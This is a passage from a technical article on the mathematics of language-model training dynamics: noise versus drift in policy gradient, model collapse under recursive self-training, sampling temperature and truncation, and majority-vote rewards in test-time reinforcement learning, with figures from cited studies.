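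Noise can also outweigh a small drift. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) studies a case where the two best answers' average rewards differ by a small gap Δ and many other answers are much worse. The better of the two would always stay ahead without noise, but with noise either can win by chance while the bad answers are disappearing. According to Lattimore's informal argument, the log-odds between the top two have a mean of about 2Δ and a standard deviation of about √η, both multiplied by the same growing factor. For a gap of 0.002, the noise is therefore larger than the drift once η exceeds about 0.000016. Lattimore proves that the worse of the two can then stay ahead for a very long time in a continuous-time version of the update, and simulations of the ordinary update show the same behaviour.

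### What a continuous-time limit keeps

Many analyses replace the separate updates with a smooth process. The simplest version lets η shrink while the number of steps grows as 1/η. This keeps the drift, including how it changes with the probabilities, and drops the noise and the second-order terms. The resulting ordinary differential equation describes long runs well when the drift is clearly different from zero.

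A drift-diffusion equation keeps more. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, derive one for two answers with noisy rewards. If x is the probability of answer 1, it has the form

dx/dt = u(x) + √(2D(x)) · noise

u(x) = η x(1−x)(r_1 − r_2) + (η²/2)(1−2x)·M

Here r_1 and r_2 are the average rewards, and M is a positive number that depends on the rewards and on x. u(x) is the average change per step, and 2D(x) is the variance of that change. Fabbricatore and Palyulin borrow terms from population genetics, calling the part of u proportional to η "selection", because it favours the better answer, and the part proportional to η² "mutations", because it pushes x away from 0 and 1. The equation keeps the mean and variance of each step but drops its skewness and the individual jumps.

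The jumps matter here because Fabbricatore and Palyulin use a natural policy gradient, which measures step length by the change in probabilities. When the model samples answer 1 and receives reward R, the answer's log-odds change by ηR/x, which is large if its probability x is small. With x = 0.001, η = 0.01 and R = 1, one sample changes the log-odds by 10 and raises x to 0.957, whereas the second-order expansion gives 0.061. So even if η looks small, the expansion fails when the model samples a rare answer, unless η is also small compared with that answer's probability.

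The ordinary update doesn't have this problem. Repeating the calculation for the tabular softmax model with one sample per update gives

u(x) ≈ 2x²(1−x)² [η(r_1 − r_2) + η²(1−2x)·M]

One sample changes the log-odds by at most 2η|R|, however rare the answer is. The second-order term is small whenever ηM is small compared with the difference in average rewards. This term also vanishes as x approaches 0, so the strong push away from 0 in the natural-gradient equation does not occur in ordinary training.

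Even when the jumps are small, a diffusion can misrepresent a short training run. An answer with probability 0.001 should appear about once in 16 batches of 64, but there is a 36 per cent chance that it never appears. Its probability goes through long stretches of small decreases with occasional jumps, whereas the noise in a diffusion is smooth and symmetric. The approximation becomes reasonable over periods long enough for the answer to appear many times, provided each appearance has only a small effect.

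*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves that the discrete update approaches a diffusion as the number of steps per unit of time, n, increases, if the reward noise grows as √n and the average rewards stay fixed. Over a fixed period, the error in average quantities shrinks as 1/√n, or as 1/n if the reward noise has no skewness. The constant in this bound depends on the length of the period, so the theorem doesn't justify using the diffusion for an unlimited run. It also doesn't directly cover verifier rewards, because they stay between 0 and 1 and their noise can't grow as √n.

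Lattimore believes, but does not prove, that the diffusion is a good approximation of the ordinary update with a fixed η. The two are known to differ in at least one way. Earlier work on the discrete update found that η must shrink as the number of answers grows, but Lattimore's continuous-time result doesn't need this condition.

A proof that training converges doesn't show that the first-order approximation is accurate before convergence. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that training with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise, converges at any constant step size. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this result to noisy updates, but finds that large steps can leave the model on long plateaus. A model can therefore converge to the predicted result even if its probabilities during training are very different from the predicted ones, and a rare answer's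 probability may differ from the prediction for most of a real training run.

Some recent results give explicit step sizes η at which the drift dominates. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a single best answer, Jia and Ouyang show that η is small enough if it is at most the gap between the best and second-best average rewards, divided by twice the number of answers. With 1,000 answers and a gap of 1, that limit is 0.0005. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) gives a condition that also allows several answers to tie for best. With 1,000 answers, 1,000 steps and a gap of 1, the limit is about 0.0006. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and assume one sample per update.

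| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The predicted gain is larger than r²/8 | The answer may actually lose probability; predicted losses remain losses |
| The calculation uses up-to-date probabilities | Even the direction of later changes may be wrong |
| The drift is large compared with the second-order terms | A first-order calculation no longer shows which answers gain on average |
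| The accumulated drift is large compared with the accumulated noise | Chance can decide which answer wins |
| For a diffusion, the answer appears many times and each appearance has a small effect | Smooth noise misrepresents long declines and sudden jumps |
| For a natural gradient, η is small compared with the answer's probability | The expansion fails when the model samples the rare answer |

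## Does training on unfiltered samples favour the commonest answer?

Training on unfiltered samples does not favour the most common answer on average, provided that it uses exact samples from the current model and takes one step per batch. Under these conditions, plain self-training, which gives every sample a weight of 1, causes no expected drift in the logits. Probability can still concentrate on a few answers, but which ones depends on chance. Training systematically favours the most common answer when the sampling itself favours likely outputs, for example at a low temperature.

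### Zero drift

For one sample y, plain self-training follows the gradient of log p_y. Since p∇log p = ∇p, and the probabilities always sum to one, the average over samples is

**Σ_y p_y ∇log p_y = ∇ Σ_y p_y = ∇1 = 0**

This is the score-function identity. It doesn't depend on the tabular softmax model, so it also holds for the parameters of a neural network, as long as the update is a fixed multiple of the gradient. (AdamW's rescaling breaks this condition, and can shrink a rare answer's occasional large gains more than its frequent small losses.)

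In the tabular model, Δz_i = η(c_i − p_i), and the average of the batch share c_i is p_i. The expected change in every logit is therefore zero, and so is the expected change in the log-odds between any two answers, however much more likely one is than the other.

That leaves the noise. A sample pushes the log-odds of i over j up if it gives i, down if it gives j, and otherwise only by the constant part. The random part is +1 with probability p_i, −1 with probability p_j and 0 otherwise, so its mean square is p_i + p_j and its mean is p_i − p_j. For a batch of N samples,

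**variance of the change in log-odds = (η²/N) · [p_i + p_j − (p_i − p_j)²]**

For two answers with probability 0.5 each, with η = 0.1 and N = 64, the standard deviation of the change in log-odds is 0.0125 per update. After 1,000 updates the standard deviation is about 0.4, enough to turn an even split into 60–40 in either direction. At a 99–1 split the variance per update is only 4 per cent as large, so the random walk slows as one answer approaches certainty.

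The three answers used earlier, at 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, show why this process can look biased. With one sample per update and η = 1, there are only three possible results:

| Sampled answer | Chance | New p of answer 1 | New p of answer 2 | New p of answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.70 | 0.796 | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Answer 2 | 0.25 | 0.376 | 0.573 | 0.051 |
| Answer 3 | 0.05 | 0.518 | 0.290 | 0.193 |
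| Average | | 0.677 | 0.272 | 0.051 |

The log-odds of answer 1 over answer 3 change by +0.35, −0.65 or −1.65, depending on which answer is sampled, and weighted by their probabilities these changes add up to exactly zero. Someone who watched only a few updates would still conclude that training favours answer 1, because in 70 per cent of cases answer 1 gains probability and answer 3 loses a fifth of its own.

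The leading answer's average probability falls slightly, from 0.70 to 0.677. Near certainty, a step down in log-odds lowers the leading answer's probability more than an equal step up raises it. This effect is of order η²/N, so it is tiny at ordinary step sizes. With two answers, a second-order expansion gives an average change in the collision probability S2 of (4η²/N)·u²(6u − 1), where u is the product of the two probabilities. S2 therefore rises on average only while the less common answer has a probability above about 21 per cent.

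### Refitting the model to each batch

At the other extreme, training continues on each batch until the model fits it completely. The update η(c_i − p_i) is zero only when p_i = c_i, so each answer's new probability equals its share of the batch. The model then samples the next batch from these new probabilities.

Biologists have studied this process for about a century as the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift. *Population genetics* (Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen, 2024) describes a population of fixed size N in which each generation is N random draws, with replacement, from the one before. One gene variant eventually takes over, even though none has an advantage. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that word frequencies follow exactly the same process when a simple language model repeatedly replaces its whole training corpus with its own output.

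If a batch misses an answer, a full refit sets that answer's probability to zero, and no later batch can contain it. An answer with probability 0.02 is missing from a batch of 32 about 52 per cent of the time. If it appears, its probability rises to at least 1/32, or 0.031. The average over both cases is exactly 0.02, so a full refit preserves each answer's average probability. A single gradient step preserves the average log-odds instead.

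Diversity falls all the same. Take 1 − S2, the chance that two samples differ, as its measure. Two draws from the refitted model pick the same item of the batch with probability 1/N. Otherwise they pick two independent samples from the old model, which differ with probability 1 − S2. On average, therefore,

**new (1 − S2) = (1 − 1/N) · old (1 − S2)**

In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive this result for a model that predicts the next token. With batches of 32, expected diversity halves in about 22 rounds.

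Every run ends with only one answer left. An answer's average probability across runs never changes, and its final probability in each run is either 0 or 1, so **its chance of being the one left equals its starting share**. An answer that starts at 0.6 is the one left in 60 per cent of runs, and an answer that starts at 0.02 is the one left in 2 per cent. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) uses the same kind of argument to prove collapse in a more general setting. It treats each probability as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its present one, and assumes that no outside data enter the loop.

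Rare answers vanish long before the final takeover. Seddik and colleagues bound the average time to total collapse between something proportional to N and something proportional to N², and their simulations suggest that it is close to N. For a single symbol, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that

chance of surviving to round k ≥ 1 − exp(−λ/k)

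where λ is the number of times the symbol occurred in the original data. A word with 100 occurrences has at least a 63 per cent chance of surviving 100 rounds. For an answer at 0.02 and batches of 32, λ is only 0.64. A sharper version of the bound then gives survival chances of at least 47 per cent after one round, 18 per cent after five and 10 per cent after ten.

Suresh and colleagues also simulated models that generated a million tokens per round, starting from Wikipedia text. Their proof covers only the frequencies of single symbols, but in the simulations the bounds held even for 16-gram models, which predict each token from the 15 before it.

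They conclude that forgetting is slow, while Seddik and colleagues call collapse relatively fast. The results are compatible because the speed depends on the number of samples per context. A common word may occur thousands of times in a corpus, but a training run often draws only 8 to 64 responses to a question.

### How many steps on one batch?

Real training usually falls between these extremes. If training takes K small steps on each batch instead of one, the log-odds change by about K times as much per batch, so the variance per batch is about K² times as large. The same number of steps uses only 1/K as many batches, so the total variance is about K times as large. Reusing samples therefore makes the random walk noisier even before the model fits any batch closely.

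This growth stops once the probabilities approach the batch shares, which takes longer for rare answers than for common ones. Each step moves logit i in proportion to c_i − p_i, and a change in that logit moves p_i roughly in proportion to p_i, so fitting answer i takes on the order of 1/(ηp_i) steps.

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, and trains on a batch that misses the second. If t is η times the number of steps, then for small steps

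dp/dt = −2p²(1 − p)

At η = 0.1, p takes about 250 steps (t ≈ 25) to fall from 0.02 to 0.01, and about 4,800 steps to fall from 0.02 to 0.001. A softmax probability never reaches exactly zero in a finite number of steps, so the permanent loss in the Wright–Fisher model is a limiting case. This doesn't establish whether such an answer can recover in practice.

Riis studies another intermediate case, in which each round replaces only a fraction α of the corpus. For a word with frequency p, the variance added per round is then α²p(1 − p)/M, where M is the number of new tokens. Replacing a tenth of the corpus therefore adds a hundredth of the variance of a full replacement with the same M. A word missing from the new text can also survive in the part of the corpus that remains.

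### Temperature and truncation create real drift

The zero-drift result requires the samples to come from p itself. If they come from another distribution q, the average batch share is q_i, and

**expected change in z_i = η(q_i − p_i)**

Sampling answers at temperature T makes q_i proportional to p_i^(1/T). At T = 0.6, which Zuo and colleagues used for some of their models, probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become about 0.839, 0.151 and 0.010. The expected logit changes are +0.139η, −0.099η and −0.040η. The log-odds of answer 1 over answer 3 rise by 0.179η on average, while the standard deviation from sampling 64 answers is about 0.050η. The drift is therefore larger than the noise in a single batch, and it continues in the same direction with new samples as long as one answer is more probable than the others.

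With a full refit, large batches and the same temperature, each round divides all log-odds by T. The odds of answer 1 over answer 3 go from 14 to 81 after one round and to about 200,000 after three. A temperature above 1 instead moves the answers towards equal probabilities.

Truncation removes unlikely options before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold. If truncation removes answer 3 in the example, the expected logit changes for answers 1, 2 and 3 are +0.037η, +0.013η and −0.050η. The excluded answer keeps losing probability. Once it has almost none left, the drift nearly stops, which doesn't happen with temperature sampling. The drift continues only if the most likely answer grows enough to push another below the cut-off.

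In a language model, these settings act on tokens and favour common *responses*, which may not give the most common *answer*. Suppose six responses, with probability 0.1 each, end in answer A, and one response with probability 0.4 ends in answer B. If the model chooses each response in a single step, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before normalising them. A then has a weight of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 and B has 0.16, so B makes up 73 per cent of the samples. Low-temperature self-training would favour B, even though A was originally the more common answer.

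### Experiments on recursive training

Researchers call the decline of models trained repeatedly on model output "model collapse". If neutral drift, meaning chance alone, drives this decline, variety should fall but average correctness should not. Under a full refit, the expected probability of a correct answer stays constant, so losses on some questions should roughly balance gains on others.

An experiment with code models contradicts the second part. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, ran five rounds of recursive training on four models. In each round the current model wrote 5,000 samples, and the next model trained on them for 3,000 steps. Without any filter, the percentage of generated programs that solved the test problems fell on both main benchmarks:

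| Model | HumanEval+ before | HumanEval+ after | MBPP+ before | MBPP+ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 29.4 | 1.9 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 49.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 58.2 | 8.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 | 21.4 |

Much of the decline came early, with SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score down to 9.2 per cent after one round. Keeping only programs that compiled didn't prevent the decline, and it left StarCoder2-3B with a HumanEval+ score of 8.5 per cent, lower than after unfiltered training. Such large, one-sided losses suggest a bias in the training itself, so they are poor evidence about neutral drift. Song and colleagues also measured correctness, so their results don't show how many different solutions the models still produced.

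The model of inheritance in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) matches Wright–Fisher drift exactly. Real networks add approximation error, optimisation noise and built-in preferences, which might make up such a bias. The study treats a trained network as Wright–Fisher drift plus a bias with a direction and a measurable size.

A model's text can also lose variety without a matching loss of correctness. In *No Model Required* (2026), Mitchell trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for six generations on its own long-form texts. Each generation produced 80 documents at temperature 1.0, and the unfiltered run trained on a random 40 of them for three passes. By the end, its text carried 0.79 bits of new information per word, compared with 1.43 in a parallel run that selected the documents with the least repetitive phrasing. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell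 from 72.9 to about 65 per cent in every run, mostly in the first generation. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not fall significantly.

Mitchell's sampling temperature gives no reason to expect drift towards likely text. But each generation trained on an average of one document per topic, so noise alone could have removed a lot of variety. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that noise from the effect of the network's bias.

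One round of training on unfiltered samples can improve a model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and trained the model on those solutions without checking them. This raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent, and its pass@5 on the hard problems from 31.1 to 54.1 per cent.

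Their temperature tests agree well with the refit calculation. A model refitted to samples at temperature T_train and then sampled at T_eval should behave like the original model at temperature T_train × T_eval. Without truncation, a curve based on this product alone explained 75 per cent of the variation in pass@1 and peaked when the product was near 1.2.

That is only part of the explanation, because changing the original model's temperature did not work as well as training. Across the temperatures tested, the original model scored between 41.3 and 43.5 per cent. Truncation made a further difference. The best run in this set of tests sampled its training data at temperature 2.0 from the ten most likely tokens at each position, and reached 49.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues argue that truncation removes wrong tokens where only one continuation works, while a high temperature preserves several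 options where several would work. Their recipe therefore combines truncation, which causes drift against rare tokens, with a high temperature, which spreads probability among the tokens that remain.

They also take the larger gains in pass@5 as a sign that diversity survived. This is weak evidence, because if the success rate on a question rises from 0.1 to 0.2, pass@5 rises from 0.41 to 0.67 whether the correct programs are varied or identical. The gains were also not universal, as GPT-OSS-20B's pass@5 on an older set of problems fell from 83.4 to 82.1 per cent. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training on a model's raw output can hurt performance, and that further gains come when the model first checks and filters its own solutions.

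### What real data change

Mixing real data into every round stops the repeated loss of diversity. Suppose each round trains on the same 32 real samples and 32 new ones from the current model. An answer's fitted probability is then the average of its share of the real samples and its share of the new ones, so it can never fall below half its real share. Expected diversity settles about 1 per cent below that of the real samples. With only the 32 new samples, it would fall by 3 per cent every round.

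Mixing real data with synthetic data protects an answer because it occurs in the real data, whether or not it is correct. Seddik and colleagues tested such a mixture on a small transformer that learned to imitate Shakespeare letter by letter. Its predictions stayed stable over the generations, while the predictions of a model trained only on synthetic text moved further and further from the original.

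Keeping old data also helps when all the new data are synthetic. If every round adds 32 samples to a growing pool, those added in round t make up only 1/t of the pool and reduce expected diversity by a fraction 1/(32t²). If the first batch is real, these losses add up to about 2 per cent over an unlimited number of rounds. In simulations by Seddik and colleagues, which ran for 500 generations, models trained on samples from all earlier generations collapsed completely in only one of 100 runs. Training on only the most recent few generations delayed collapse but did not prevent it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose work Mitchell summarises, proved that the error stays bounded when training keeps all earlier real and synthetic data.

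The initial error can still vanish if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show that if round s gives real data a weight of α_s, the remaining fraction of the initial error is the product of all the factors (1 − α_s). This product goes to zero if the weights add up to infinity. Weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink the error towards zero, while weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on never remove more than half of it.

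## What happens when the reward is agreement with the majority?

Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own samples systematically favors the most common answer, whereas plain self-training does not. In the tabular softmax model, the most common answer gains probability on average, whether it is right or wrong, and rare answers lose it. TTRL, which trains on such a reward, still improves accuracy in most published tests, partly because the most common answer is often right. But it can also make the model fail questions it used to answer correctly, which the single-question theory doesn't predict.

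### The collision probability as a threshold

The simplest reward of this kind is the agreement reward, R_i = p_i, the chance that another sample gives the same answer. In a batch of N, each sample's reward is the fraction of the other N − 1 samples that agree with it. The average reward is the collision probability, S2 = Σ_j p_j², so answer i has an expected advantage of p_i − S2. Hwang and Hwang analyse this reward under two update rules.

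Under natural policy gradient, each logit moves in proportion to the advantage, and for small steps

change in log p_i ≈ η (p_i − S2)

**An answer grows exactly when its probability exceeds S2.**

Under the ordinary gradient, an answer's advantage counts only as often as the model samples the answer, so its logit moves by ηp_i(p_i − S2) on average. The normalisation term then subtracts the average of these changes, which is S3 − S2², where S3 is Σ_j p_j³:

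change in log p_i ≈ η [p_i(p_i − S2) − (S3 − S2²)]

The subtracted quantity is the variance of p_j when the model draws answer j, so it is never negative. An answer with probability below S2 therefore becomes less likely under both rules, but under the ordinary gradient, an answer with probability slightly above S2 can become less likely too.

Take four answers with probabilities 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. Then S2 is 0.325, S3 is 0.115 and S3 − S2² is 0.0094. The changes in log p, in units of η, are:

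| Probability | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +0.075 | +0.0206 |
| 0.35 | +0.025 | −0.0006 |
| 0.20 | −0.125 | −0.0344 |
| 0.05 | −0.275 | −0.0231 |

At first, the runner-up's probability rises under the natural gradient and falls very slightly under the ordinary one. The rise ends when the probability reaches about 0.357, because S2 grows as the model concentrates and overtakes it at that point.

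The answer at 0.05 becomes less likely under both rules. Under the ordinary gradient, it loses a smaller share of its probability than the answer at 0.20, because the model seldom samples it and training therefore seldom penalises it directly. A very rare answer loses probability almost entirely through normalisation, at a proportional rate of about η(S3 − S2²). Under the natural gradient, the rate is about ηS2, which here is 35 times as large for the same η.

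### Rewarding only the winner

TTRL's reward is harsher on the runner-up, which earns nothing if it loses the vote. Suppose the batch is large enough that the model's leading answer, m, always wins the vote. Its expected advantage is 1 − p_m, and every other answer has an advantage of −p_m. Under the ordinary gradient, the same first-order calculation gives, for any answer i other than m,

change in log p_i ≈ −η p_m [p_i + p_m(1 − p_m) − Σ_{j≠m} p_j²]

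No other answer is more probable than m, so the last sum can't exceed p_m(1 − p_m), and the bracket is always positive. **Every answer except the leader loses probability.** In the example, log p changes by +0.21η for the leader, −0.17η for the runner-up and −0.05η for the rarest answer. The leader gains about ten times as fast as it did under the agreement reward.

A real vote is less certain. With 64 samples, the answer at 0.40 beats the answer at 0.35 only about two times in three.

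### Does the leading answer take over completely?

He, Zuo and colleagues state conditions under which it does, in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). In their analysis, each round of training begins with a vote, which fixes the reward for that round. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model at the start of the round. The exact solution multiplies the odds of the majority answer, against all other answers combined, by e^(1/β). A single gradient step moves the model only part of the way to that solution.

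Their theorem makes two assumptions:

- the majority answer is the same in every round;
- its probability rises in every round.

The majority answer's probability converges geometrically to 1, with the remaining probability shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. Responses that end in the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so in the limit the model still reasons in different ways but always gives that answer.

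The second assumption is too weak as stated. A probability that goes 0.60, 0.65, 0.675 and so on, with each rise half the last, keeps rising but never passes 0.70. The proof uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution. The rate e^(−1/β) holds only if every update covers the whole distance.

The ordinary gradient in the tabular model doesn't meet the stronger condition. With two answers and a minority of probability u, the expected log-odds grow by 2ηu(1 − u) per update, so a small u shrinks by about 2ηu². Falling from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 450/η updates, and the next tenfold fall takes ten times as many. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up this last stage by a factor of about √(N − 1), or 5.6 for groups of 32, but the decline still slows in the same way. The leading answer wins in either case. The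 minority just fades more slowly than the theorem suggests. (The natural gradient does give geometric convergence, because each update multiplies the odds by e^η.)

He and colleagues checked their theorem on four MATH-500 problems, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers' share of the samples rose from between 6.6 and 15.1 per cent to between 98.5 and 99.8 per cent after 50 steps, and none of them lost the lead. The share of all other answers fell by a factor of 11 to 44 between steps 20 and 50, without the slowdown that the tabular calculation predicts. A network's shared parameters and its optimizer could both explain the difference, and four problems are too few to establish the rate.

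Hwang and Hwang prove which answer wins without assuming that the majority stays the same. Their corollary covers the agreement reward combined with a weak pull towards equal probabilities, where the pull's strength c is below 1/n for n answers. From almost every starting point, the model settles in a state where the initially most common answer leads. With ten answers and c = 0.05, the leading answer ends with probability 0.953 and each of the others with 0.005.

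The corollary doesn't cover TTRL's majority reward, but a broader result in the same work does. If the training rule treats all answers alike, the expected updates never change the order of their probabilities. Two answers would have to become equally probable before they could change places, and the rule would then treat them identically, so they would stay equal. On a single question, then, small expected updates can change how far ahead the most probable answer is, but they can't move a correct answer from second place to first.

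### Keeping the reference model fixed

A different assumption about the KL penalty gives a much less drastic result. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) study a model that trains on one question and then resets before the next, in an appendix to *SIMIT*, a work on self-improving vision-language models. Their penalty measures divergence from the initial model, p_0, in every round. With exact optimisation, the new probabilities are

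new p(a) = p_0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where r is the current reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The current model affects this formula only by deciding which answer wins the vote. If the wrong answer m always wins, the correct answer a* has the same probability after every round:

new p(a*) = p_0(a*) / [1 + p_0(m)(e^(1/β) − 1)]

If the reference model stays fixed, training suppresses the correct answer once, and further rounds add nothing. In the analysis by He and colleagues, each round uses the result of the last one as its reference, so the factors of e^(1/β) multiply. The results differ in this way even when both assume exact optimisation and the same majority reward.

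Suppose a wrong answer starts at 0.6, the correct answer at 0.3 and a third at 0.1, with β = 1. The correct answer's probability is then:

| Rounds | Moving reference | Fixed reference | Fixed reference, reward divided by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.148 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.148 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.148 | effectively 0 |

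The last column adds GRPO's normalisation, and the losses accumulate again. Kaya and colleagues note that dividing the reward by its standard deviation s is the same as replacing β with βs, and they limit their claim about repeated rounds to unnormalised rewards. As the majority grows, s shrinks, which weakens the penalty and lets the majority grow further. The table uses the exact standard deviation, but when s is computed from a group of 32 samples, it can't be below 0.17 unless the samples are unanimous, so with β = 1 the correct answer's probability would stop falling at about 0.0016.

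Even without normalisation, the one-time loss can be very large. With β = 0.1, a single round with a fixed reference raises the majority's odds as much as ten rounds with a moving reference and β = 1. Hwang and Hwang give TTRL's coefficient as 0.001. At that value, exact optimisation would multiply the majority's odds by e^1000, so in practice only stopping early could protect the rare answer. Some TTRL experiments omit the penalty.

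The fixed-reference analysis also proves that the initial majority answer remains the most probable, which the geometric-convergence theorem only assumes. The most probable answer is therefore right exactly as often after training as before. Training on one question at a time can make a single sample as accurate as the original model's majority vote, but no better.

### What more votes can do

The proof just described uses exact probabilities, while a real vote counts a finite number of samples. Wang and colleagues bound the resulting error for a question with two possible answers. If the correct answer has probability ρ and the vote uses an odd number m of samples, the chance that the vote disagrees with the model's true majority is at most

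exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This falls exponentially as m grows. If the true majority is wrong, however, disagreeing with it is the only way to get the right label, so a larger vote makes the right label less likely:

| Samples in the vote | Chance of the right label, ρ = 0.6 | Chance of the right label, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 65 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

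Collecting more votes cannot show which of the two columns applies. Wang and colleagues point out that a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a decisive right one, and that it is generally impossible to tell them apart without outside information.

Chance matters more when the leading answers start close together. Kaya and colleagues extend the analysis to several rounds and any number of answers, again with exact updates and a fixed reference. With 32 samples per round, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.75 or above has at least a 98 per cent chance of staying in the lead for ten rounds. When the top two answers start at 0.40 and 0.35, Kaya and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee, even with 64 samples per round. A few early votes can then move a correct answer into the lead or out of it.

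### Correct answers that start ahead and lose

On a single question, then, a correct answer with a comfortable lead should keep it. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lin, Kuai and colleagues followed individual problems through TTRL runs and found many where the correct answer lost such a lead. They trained three models on mathematics benchmarks, with 64 samples per vote, 32 of which went into the update. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, used no KL penalty, and averaged the results over five runs.

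They compared each problem's accuracy over the first three checkpoints with its accuracy over the last five. A problem counts as degraded if it started at 0.5 or above and fell by more than 0.2. It counts as learned if it rose from below 0.15 to at least 0.5. On MATH-500, the percentages were:

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8 | 0.2 | 43.9 | 52.1 |
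| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 0.6 | 77.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 52.9 | 89.1 |

Lin and colleagues then looked at the problems that degraded and those that were wrong throughout. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer at first won about 58 per cent of the votes on these problems. By the last third of training it won almost none. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the correct-answer extinction window. The winning answer changed often during this period. While it was changing, 41.1 per cent of samples were correct, compared with 3.3 per cent once it had settled.

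Degraded problems make up about 60 per cent of this group, and the rest were wrong throughout. The starting correct-vote rate of 58 per cent is therefore roughly what we would expect if the correct answer initially led on nearly all the problems that later degraded and on almost none of the others. This suggests that most of the damage came from correct answers losing their lead, and much less from leading wrong answers displacing rare correct ones.

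That violates the first assumption of the geometric-convergence theorem. Chance is unlikely to be the cause. Accuracy on the degraded problems fell by an average of 0.63, so it must have started at an average of at least 0.63. An answer with probability 0.63 loses a 64-sample vote to a single rival only about 2 per cent of the time. A more plausible cause is training on other questions, which changes the same parameters.

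How much damage the training did is less certain than whether it did any. The Llama model's pass@1 rose by 8 points, yet accuracy fell on 60.2 per cent of its problems, a figure that includes some smaller declines. The published categories and the average fall of 0.63 imply a final accuracy of at most about 45 per cent, below the reported 52.1, so the two sets of figures must come from different checkpoints or ways of measuring accuracy.

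A similar reversal happens with larger training sets. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with the majority reward. Its accuracy on three benchmarks at first matched or beat that of a model trained with the correct answers, but later fell while the majority reward kept rising. The rewards also became less accurate. The most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse until about step 1,000.

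They attribute the collapse to sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. But if every question kept its initial majority answer, sharpening would move accuracy on the training problems to that of the original majority vote and leave it there. For the rewards to keep getting less accurate, some majority answers must change from right to wrong.

### When TTRL improves accuracy

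Suppose every question does end up with its initially leading answer, and let q be the starting probability of the correct answer. A question gains 1 − q if the correct answer leads and loses q if it doesn't. **TTRL then improves accuracy when the gains on questions with a correct leader outweigh the losses on the rest.**

Average accuracy alone doesn't show whether training has made correct answers rarer on some questions. Suppose that on one question the correct answer has probability 0.30 and the rest is spread over dozens of wrong answers. On another, the correct answer has probability 0.45 and a single wrong answer has 0.55. Training raises the probability of the correct answer to 1 on the first question and lowers it to 0 on the second, although the model was initially more likely to get the second right. Average pass@1 rises from 0.375 to 0.50, while average pass@64 falls from almost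 1 to 0.50.

An experiment by Hwang and Hwang comes close to this limit. They chose 128 MATH-500 problems so that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's leading answer was wrong on half of them, so the predicted final accuracy was 0.50. After 200 steps of TTRL with groups of 8, pass@1 had risen from 0.354 to 0.481. In six runs, on 66 to 79 per cent of the problems that could be assessed, at least 95 per cent of the samples gave the same answer. However, when a separate reward model picked the best of 32 solutions, accuracy fell from 0.603 before training to 0.526 after.

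The limit also fits results from a vision-language model. Kaya and colleagues found that TTRL raised BAGEL-7B's scores on 17 benchmarks by an average of 0.59 per cent over the untrained model. A majority vote over 32 samples, without any training, raised them by 0.41 per cent.

Wang and colleagues give the broadest comparison, with five models and six benchmarks. They report the final checkpoint of each run, so a method gets no credit for an early peak. TTRL improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 cases, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. Some of the contrasts are large:

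| Model | Benchmark | Before | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
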